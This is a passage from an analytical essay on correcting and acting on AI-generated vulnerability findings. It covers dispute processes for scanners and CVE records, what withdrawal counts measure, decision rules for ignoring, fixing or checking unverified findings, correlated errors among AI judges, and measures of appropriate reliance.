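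The PCI Security Standards Council's rules (2017) let customers dispute a finding if the scanner reported it incorrectly or if other safeguards reduce the risk. One common false positive occurs when someone patches software without changing its version number. The scanner detects the old number and reports the patch as missing.

A customer who disputes a finding has to prove that it is wrong. Tenable asks for evidence such as a screenshot or configuration file, with a description of when, where and how the customer obtained it (*Dispute Reasons*). A certified engineer then accepts or rejects the dispute (*Disputes*). Qualys tells customers to fix every other vulnerability and rescan before they contest a finding (*Submit False Positive Requests*), which keeps the review short but delays the correction.

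An AI audit publisher could adopt the same standard of evidence. For instance, a maintainer who rejects a finding could attach the reproducer's output on an unmodified build, with the version and date. The publisher could then test the rejection, and later readers could see why the finding was removed.

Customers want to pass, so they have a strong reason to contest false positives but no comparable reason to complain when the scanner misses something. Because the people disputing a finding are the scanning company's own customers, the engineer reviewing the dispute may feel pressure to accept it. Tenable tries to counter this by making its assessors responsible for ensuring that the evidence would satisfy the other parties to the assessment.

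### Declaring a product unaffected

A finding can be correct for a library but not apply to a product that contains it. The certificate-copying flaw in wolfSSL, for example, doesn't affect products built without certain options. Suppliers can report this in VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a family of machine-readable formats, by marking a product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that marks a product "not affected" should give the reason, for instance that the product doesn't contain the vulnerable code or that an attacker can't reach it. A customer's scanner can then hide the alert.

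VEX doesn't withdraw the original finding, which may still be correct for other products. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot that puts similar statements into CVE records. Since May 2026, Cisco, HeroDevs, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Siemens have been able to add information about how a vulnerability affects their products, so customers don't have to look for it on each supplier's website.

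A supplier's statement that its product is unaffected by a vulnerability can also be wrong. The supplier knows its product best, but it also benefits from having fewer alerts. If the statement is wrong, customers' tools may hide a real vulnerability, and nobody will have a reason to look at it again. A security team can check the reason the supplier gives. The team can often confirm that a component is absent, but it is harder to confirm that an attacker can't reach one that is present.

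### What a withdrawal count measures

It is tempting to treat the number of withdrawals as a measure of how often a publisher is wrong. But a wrong finding disappears only if somebody contests it and the objection succeeds. If *e* is the share of findings that are wrong, *o* the chance that somebody contests a wrong one, and *s* the chance that the objection succeeds, the share withdrawn for error is

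*e* × *o* × *s*.

The number of findings a publisher withdraws depends on how easy it is to object, as well as on how many findings are wrong. Suppose two publishers each release 1,000 findings. The first gets 10% wrong, but objecting is easy, so people contest 80% of the errors and succeed 90% of the time. It withdraws 72 findings. The second gets 30% wrong, but objecting is so tedious that people contest only 10% of the errors, with the same success rate. It withdraws 27, fewer than half as many as the first, despite making three times as many errors. If nobody objected, it would withdraw none, and an outsider couldn't tell whether its findings were accurate or just uncontested.

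The CVE catalogue shows how hard such counts are to interpret. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted rejected and disputed records as of January 2026. The combined figures below include rejections both with and without an earlier dispute.

| CVE year | All records | Rejected before publication | Rejected after publication | Of those, previously disputed | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
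| 2023 | 31,103 | 517 | 86 | 17 | 126 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 547 | 190 | 82 | 105 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 1,545 | 103 | 18 | 120 |

CVE numbering authorities rejected fewer than 0.5% of each year's CVE records after publication. Tod Beardsley, who wrote the analysis and sits on the CVE board, suggests that most records may be basically sound, or that few people may dispute them because doing so is too much trouble, but his figures can't show which explanation is right. The count also appears to leave out disputes that ended with a corrected record and no tag, so it doesn't measure how often objections succeed.

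A critical report on the catalogue, covered by SecurityBrief US, gives some support to the second explanation. It found that maintainers often fix a questionable bug because that takes less effort than disputing the record. The fix then looks like agreement, which is a further reason for caution in treating an accepted fix as proof of a vulnerability.

The withdrawal rate also depends on how many entries the ledger holds. In early September, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries among the 2,736 in Anthropic's ledger (9.0%). By November, he counted 419 among 7,349 (5.7%). Withdrawals had grown by 71%, but their share had fallen by more than a third because the ledger had grown faster. Duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 over the same period, probably mostly because Anthropic cleaned up its records, not because the quality of its findings suddenly declined.

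A verdict on every finding in a batch is much more informative than a count of withdrawals, which depends on who chose to object. curl's maintainers judged all 45 vulnerabilities OSS Scanner reported. A publisher could get a similar result by asking maintainers to judge a random sample and reporting how many didn't reply.

### Missed vulnerabilities

All these channels depend on somebody noticing an error. Maintainers have a reason to object to a false positive because it wastes their time, but a missed flaw seldom prompts anyone to object. The CVE appeals process can overturn a refusal to record a flaw, as the researcher in curl's case hoped it would, but only if somebody already knows about the flaw.

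An audit publisher could correct its clean reports by using later security advisories. Advisories usually list the affected versions, and a good scope statement names the audited version. A script could compare the two and add a note to the old report whenever a later advisory covers the audited version. A note on the May scan of curl, for instance, would list the HTTP/2 flaws that were already in the code. Somebody would have to exclude flaws that were outside the audit's scope or already known at the time. The remaining flaws would give readers a minimum number of misses, though software that few people examine would still look more secure than it is.

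### Who does the work, and how far corrections travel

The people who suffer most from a wrong finding often have no part in correcting it. Stenberg estimates that libcurl, curl's library, has around thirty billion installations. Each new CVE record for it creates work for security teams around the world, whether or not the flaw could affect them. Those teams can't easily judge a claim about curl's internals, so they rely on a few maintainers to dispute wrong ones.

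Customers who successfully dispute a finding may have to dispute it again after the next scan. Halo Security's *How to Prepare for Your First PCI ASV Scan* describes merchants who disputed the same five findings every quarter because their scanning company didn't save the decisions. Halo sells a competing service, but its rivals evidently recognise the problem too. Tenable's *Clone a Dispute to an Attestation* explains how customers can copy an earlier dispute into a new assessment, and Alert Logic's *PCI Scan Disputes* explains how they can reuse comments and evidence. Reuse is risky because a server can change between scans, so a finding that was false last quarter may now be correct. A saved correction should therefore apply only to the version and configuration that somebody checked.

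Corrections also have to reach every place that copied the original finding. Members of the CVE Program must show the "disputed" tag and its explanation wherever they display a record, but many tools and databases that use CVE data belong to organisations outside the program, and any that copy only the CVE number and severity lose the tag. A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) complained that most users of CVE records have no clear way to recognise disputed ones, that disputes often stay open indefinitely, and that the damage is hard to undo once a record is public.

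VulDB, a vulnerability database, handles disputed entries better. It marks them on its website and in the data it supplies to other programs, although it can't make other companies read the marks. It also publishes the objector's reasons. If an entry is entirely wrong, VulDB revokes it and rejects the associated CVE number.

Keeping copies consistent is difficult even within one organisation. In September Garrity found 82 CVE numbers in Anthropic's main ledger but only 70 in its separate list of CVEs, and for GitHub advisories the figures were 77 and 49. He also noted that Anthropic updated the ledger in bulk, so the date shown for a newly public finding wasn't necessarily the day it appeared. Someone trying to establish what readers knew at a given time would need saved copies of the page.

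The CVE board has discussed what to do about permanently disputed records. In its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision, while others saw more value in showing both sides. Showing both sides is useful to a specialist who can weigh them, but a downstream user who can't judge the argument would get more from a decision. Another set of *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* mentions a possible public tracker for corrections, and a label showing whether anyone has validated a record, separate from whether anyone disputes it. The validation label would suit AI findings well, because most of them are unchecked and very few are disputed.

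### Learning from corrections, and trust after them

A correction is more valuable if it also prevents future mistakes. In payment-card scanning, saved decisions only stop one customer from seeing the same false positive again, and the scanner can still make that mistake elsewhere.

A scanner's developers could use curl's public verdicts to test whether feedback reduces later errors. They could give the model the issues labelled NONE, with the maintainers' reasons, and see whether curl accepts a larger share of the next batch as vulnerabilities. They would also need to run the scanner on old code with known flaws, because a model that has learned to report fewer issues might also miss more real ones.

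Admitting errors can make readers trust a publisher somewhat less. Garrity took the withdrawals and duplicates in Anthropic's ledger as a reason to question the company's published accuracy. He is one reader, and a critical one, but he could not have counted these mistakes if the company had silently deleted them. The experiments by Jones and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, because the researchers made the corrections rather than an adviser admitting its own mistakes.

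Withdrawals should affect a reader's trust in the scanner differently from their trust in the remaining findings. Suppose an audit reports 100 findings, ten of which are wrong, and the publisher later withdraws six of the wrong ones. A reader who had assumed that 95 were right now knows that no more than 94 were, and should trust the scanner's next unreviewed report a little less. But 90 of the 94 remaining findings are right, or about 96%, so the corrected list is more reliable than the reader had assumed the original was.

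## How should someone act on a finding that has not been checked?

Corrections often come too late for the people who first receive a finding. They have to decide while it is still unchecked, and they can ignore it, fix the code at once or check first. Four quantities determine which choice costs least on average:

- *p* is the chance that the finding is right.
- *L* is the expected loss if the flaw is real and stays in place.
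- *C* is the cost of a fix.
- *V* is the cost of a check.

### Ignore, fix or check

Ignoring a finding costs *pL* on average, since the loss occurs only if the flaw is real. Fixing it immediately costs *C* whether or not the flaw is real. Checking first costs *V* + *pC* on average, because the fix is needed only if the check confirms the flaw. This assumes the check is never wrong.

The table uses an *L* of 60 hours, a *C* of four hours and a *V* of one hour. These inputs and all the hours that follow are illustrative. One value of *p* is close to curl's 11%, and the other is close to the dashboard's rate for Anthropic's findings.

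| *p* | Ignore | Fix at once | Check first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 6.6 hours | 4 hours | 1.44 hours | Check |
| 0.9 | 54 hours | 4 hours | 4.6 hours | Fix |

When *p* is 90%, the check costs more than the few needless fixes it would prevent. With these inputs, checking is the cheapest option when *p* is between *V*/(*L* − *C*), or 1.8%, and 1 − *V*/*C*, or 75%.

The probability *p* and the loss *L* have to refer to the same kind of problem. Five of curl's 45 findings were vulnerabilities. If ignoring a vulnerability loses 60 hours and ignoring an ordinary bug loses none, ignoring a finding loses an average of 6.7 hours. Multiplying 60 hours by the 91% of findings that were real bugs of any kind would give 55 hours, about eight times too much.

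Real checks also make mistakes. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to write working reproducers, an AI judge recognised 451 of 464 successes (97.2%). If a check wrongly clears 2.8% of real flaws and the reader then leaves them in place, checking is better than fixing only up to a *p* of 54%. If it wrongly clears 20% of real flaws, the limit drops to 20%. A reader who strongly suspects a flaw should therefore be wary of leaving it unfixed because a mediocre check cleared it.

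### When the fix does harm

Sometimes nobody can check the finding, and a needless fix may break something. If a needless fix does five hours of harm on average, the expected loss from fixing at once is *C* + 5(1 − *p*) hours. At a *p* of 0.11, that is 8.45 hours, more than the 6.6 hours expected from ignoring the finding. At a *p* of 0.9, the expected loss is 4.5 hours from fixing and 54 from ignoring, so fixing is still far better.

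curl's reversed finding, whose proposed fix would have created a vulnerability, shows that the harm is real. Anyone who obeyed it would have spent four hours acquiring a 60-hour problem. Spread over the 40 findings that were not vulnerabilities, that is 1.5 hours of harm each. At a *p* of 0.11, ignoring becomes cheaper than fixing only once the average harm passes 2.9 hours, so reversed findings this rare would not be enough on their own. But one case in 45 is thin evidence, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 12%.

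Patches can do harm even when the finding is right. Cloudflare warns that a model left to patch freely will fix a security bug while breaking an unrelated feature or adding new bugs. Its automated fixer runs a test that must fail before the patch, and blocks the change if that test still fails afterwards or other tests break. These checks would catch many bad patches, but they might miss one based on curl's reversed finding, because a test based on the same misunderstanding could fail on the correct code and pass on the harmful version.

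### Estimating *p* from a sample

A published accuracy rate is a poor source for *p* if it comes from different software or a different definition of "right". A confidence rating is better, provided that somebody has measured its calibration. Without one, readers who can check findings can estimate *p* from their own batch:

1. Sort the findings into classes that probably differ in reliability, such as memory errors with a reproducer and access-control flaws without one.
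2. Pick findings at random within each class.
3. Check those thoroughly.
4. Use the share that proves right as *p* for the rest of that class.

If 30 sampled findings all prove right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for that class of findings is about 10%. If the true error rate were 10%, 30 correct findings in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so the sample can't rule out rates much below 10%. Getting the bound down to 1% takes about 300 correct findings in a row.

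The decision may not need that much precision. In the first example, fixing without a check was cheapest whenever *p* was above 75%, and eleven correct findings in a row are enough to put the 95% lower bound above that level. A class of findings needs a closer estimate when *p* is near a boundary between two choices.

It is often right to check the most severe findings first, but checking only those gives a biased estimate of *p*, the share of findings that are real. In an invented batch, 90 of 100 high-severity findings are vulnerabilities, compared with 44 of 400 low-severity ones. Someone who checks only the high-severity group will estimate *p* at 0.9 for the whole batch, when it is 0.27. If a fix takes four hours and a check takes one, fixing all 400 low-severity findings unchecked takes 1,600 hours, whereas checking them first and fixing only the real ones takes 576.

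The opposite bias can also occur, because a scanner that exaggerates severity puts its worst misjudgements at the top of the list, which can make the top less reliable than the rest. A team can avoid both problems by checking severe findings first and setting aside a few hours to check randomly chosen ones.

Researchers also lack the time to check every finding. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) compares AI findings with known vulnerabilities. People rechecked every match that an AI judge reported but assessed only a sample of the unmatched findings, because there were too many to inspect.

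Findings that a scanner has rejected are also worth sampling. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), models reviewed their own findings and rejected 1,350 reports. Independent review and new test runs later confirmed 27 of the rejected findings. That is roughly 2%, although several reports can describe one finding. This is also the level at which the illustrative rule switches from ignoring a finding to checking it.

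### Second opinions

Shared mistakes also limit how far a second AI opinion should raise *p*. If a reviewing model approves 90% of real findings and 20% of false ones, its approval raises *p*, the chance that a finding is right, from 0.11 to 0.36. Approval from a second, independent model raises it to 0.71, and from a third to 0.92. But if the second model also approves half of the false findings that the first approved, two approvals raise *p* to only 0.50.

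Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. The mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

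Large panels therefore add less than they seem to. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and found that changing the model family or the prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. In the example above, nine approvals would bring *p* close to 100% if the models were independent. If they provide only as much information as two independent votes, *p* is about 71%, and a proper check is still worthwhile.

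A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. None of these four studies used security findings, so the overlap may be larger or smaller for security findings.

The second model in Cloudflare's pipeline has access to deployment records, which may expose a mistake that rereading the code could not reveal. This is a better argument for trusting its review than Cloudflare's claim that different training makes the model an unbiased third party, which is hard to accept given the evidence on shared errors.

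Another disadvantage of starting from the original report is that it may bias the reviewer, a risk that *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) raises for AI judges. In the paper's system, an agent retraces the path from the attacker's input and, where possible, runs a reproducer. If the agent can't run one, the final report lists the conditions that remain unresolved.

### Buying time

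Attackers can exploit a real flaw while the reader waits for a check. Joos (2026) reports VulnCheck figures for the first half of 2026 on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier. About 23% of these flaws were attacked on or before the day of disclosure.

In the meantime, the reader can reduce the risk with a reversible measure, such as switching off the affected feature, restricting who can reach it, or adding a firewall rule that blocks the suspicious input. A rule that blocks legitimate traffic does harm, but its owner can remove it in minutes, whereas a bad patch in a released library stays on every machine that installed it.

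Suppose a finding has a *p* of 0.5 and nobody can check it for a month. That month of exposure does ten hours of harm on average if the flaw is real, and a fix does five hours of harm if it isn't.

| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix at once | 4 + 0.5 × 5 | 6.5 hours |
| Wait, then check | 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 | 8 hours |
| Add a firewall rule, then check | 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 | 4.5 hours |

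The last row assumes that the rule takes half an hour to add and prevents 80% of the loss during the wait. Without the rule, the month of exposure would make even a risky fix the better choice. At a *p* of 0.05, though, the rule would save only 0.4 hours on average, less than the time it takes to add.

Cloudflare offers its customers firewall rules alongside code patches. It prioritises flaws on busy routes that have seen recent attacks and have no protection yet, which are sensible signs that waiting will be risky. In an example Cloudflare gives for its own software, about ten of 80 bugs are urgent. Those fixes go through human review and reach production in five days, while the rest follow gradually over 15 to 20 days so that the patches don't destabilise the service.

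### Maintainer, security team and user

The three kinds of reader face different costs, so the same finding can call for different actions.

Maintainers can usually check a finding, and they can make the sender do part of the work. SRLabs recommends accepting a finding as work only if it comes with a small reproducer, a failing test, or an argument that traces a path from untrusted input to a sensitive action. If this cuts the check from an hour to 15 minutes, checking becomes the choice with the lowest expected loss for any *p* between about 0.4% and 94%.

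When time is short, the most valuable checks are on findings where ignoring and fixing have the same expected loss. With the original inputs, this happens at a *p* of about 7%, where a check saves 2.7 hours compared with either alternative. At 50%, it saves one hour. Maintainers also have to decide whose losses to count. Most of the damage from a flaw in a popular library falls on its users, so a volunteer who counts only their own hours will ignore too many findings.

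A security team that didn't write the code should often estimate *L* before *p*, because *L* is close to zero if the team's build leaves out the faulty part. Suppose a full check of a library finding takes 20 hours, while checking the build settings takes 15 minutes and rules out four findings in five. Fixing everything takes four hours per finding. Checking the settings first and fixing only what remains takes an average of 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.05 hours per finding.

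Downstream users can usually only update, wait or switch to another product. If an update takes half an hour, it is worth installing whenever *p* is above 0.8%, so the user seldom needs to assess the finding. An update often includes other fixes too. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a curl release for 14 October that fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

Until an update exists, users can either wait or switch to another product. If switching takes 40 hours, *p* would have to exceed two-thirds to justify it even if the replacement were flawless, and the replacement will have flaws too. Unless there are strong signs that the finding is right and an attack is likely, most users do better to turn off the affected feature if they can and install the update when it arrives.

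### Measuring whether reliance was appropriate

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. By this definition, someone who fixes ten findings that each have a 0.9 probability of being correct has probably over-relied once, even though fixing all ten was the policy with the lowest expected loss.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) judges reliance by expected results. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. Any shortfall from the ideal decision-maker's score consists of reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong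 cases.

For example, an audit might report 100 flaws that a maintainer at first thinks are harmless. Thirty come with strong evidence, and 27 of those are real. The other 70 have weak evidence, and 14 of those are real. If each correct verdict earns one point, rejecting all 100 findings scores 59, while accepting the 30 with strong evidence and rejecting the rest scores 83.

One reader accepts 30 findings, which is the right number, but only 20 of them are strong and ten are weak. She scores 69 on average, and her whole loss of 14 points is discrimination loss. A general warning would not help her, because she needs help telling strong findings from weak ones. Another reader accepts all 30 strong findings and 20 weak ones. He scores 71, and his loss of 12 points is reliance loss, because nobody who accepted 50 findings could have chosen better. He needs to accept fewer findings.

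Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law-school questions in the experiment by Bansal's team. Most of the participants' loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and very little came from following it too often. The exact split is uncertain because the main calculation assumes the ideal decision-maker has hindsight, which inflates the ideal score. A more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

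Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of simpler measures, which require people to record a decision before they see the advice:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first switches to the AI's correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who was right at first resists the AI's wrong advice.

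In an audit, one measure would show how often a report persuades maintainers to accept a real flaw they had dismissed, and another would show how often they continue to reject a false one.

Schemmer's team tested the measures on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance barely changed (71.9% and 69.5%). Participants rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

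The same paper argues that when nobody can detect the errors in an AI's advice, people should always follow the AI if it is more accurate than they are and never follow it otherwise. Downstream users often cannot detect such errors, but in security, wrongly ignoring a finding and wrongly acting on one have unequal consequences. If ignoring a real flaw would lose 60 hours and a harmless fix takes four, acting on the finding is worthwhile once *p* reaches about 7%, even though most findings with that *p* are wrong.

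Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found three competing approaches to measuring appropriate reliance. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results may not apply to maintainers.

### Unknown losses, catastrophes and liability

The rule often needs only a rough estimate of the loss, *L*. With a perfect check, the choice between checking and fixing doesn't depend on *L*. When *p* is 0.11, checking is better than ignoring the finding if *L* is more than about 13 hours, so a reader only has to judge whether *L* is above or below that.

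Splitting *L* into the chance of an attack and the damage it would do can also help. Joos gives Garrity's count of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers are known to have used 14 of them, or 1.3%. At that rate, an *L* of 60 hours implies damage of about 4,500 hours per attack. The true rate could be higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and others are still to come, but the chance for a given organisation could be lower, because it may not be among the victims.

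Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem for the rule. At a *p* of 0.01, ignoring a finding loses 0.6 hours on average and checking it takes 1.04, so someone following the rule would ignore it. But if one real flaw in 1,000 did a million hours of damage, that would add 1,000 hours to *L*, and ignoring the finding would lose 10.6 hours on average. Even a sample of 300 findings would probably not contain such a flaw, so an estimate of *L* based on experience leaves it out. One significant vulnerability among the 22 in curl's October release led the project to publish weeks earlier than planned.

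A team can make it a rule to check every finding in code where a failure would be disastrous, such as the code that verifies certificates, whatever the estimate of *p*. The rule should list this code by component, because a fluent report can make almost any bug sound catastrophic. The team will waste some hours on false findings, but it won't be relying on an average that a single unseen case could overturn.

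Liability gives organisations another reason not to ignore reports. If attackers later use a reported flaw, the report is evidence that the organisation was warned, and a customer or court may not care how unlikely the finding looked at the time. In principle, *L* should include this liability. Raising *L* from 60 to 100 hours lowers the probability above which checking is better than ignoring from 1.8% to 1.0%.

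Some obligations apply regardless of *p*. Cloudflare gives the example of compliance rules that require a company to fix every high-severity flaw within 30 days. If the company applies such a rule to unchecked findings, the scanner's severity rating determines the deadline, so a quick check of the rating may be worth more than usual. For findings it decides to leave alone, the company can keep a dated note of its estimate of *p*, the sample behind that estimate, any interim measure and when it will review the finding. How much protection the note gives depends on the contract and the law, but it at least shows that somebody considered the report.
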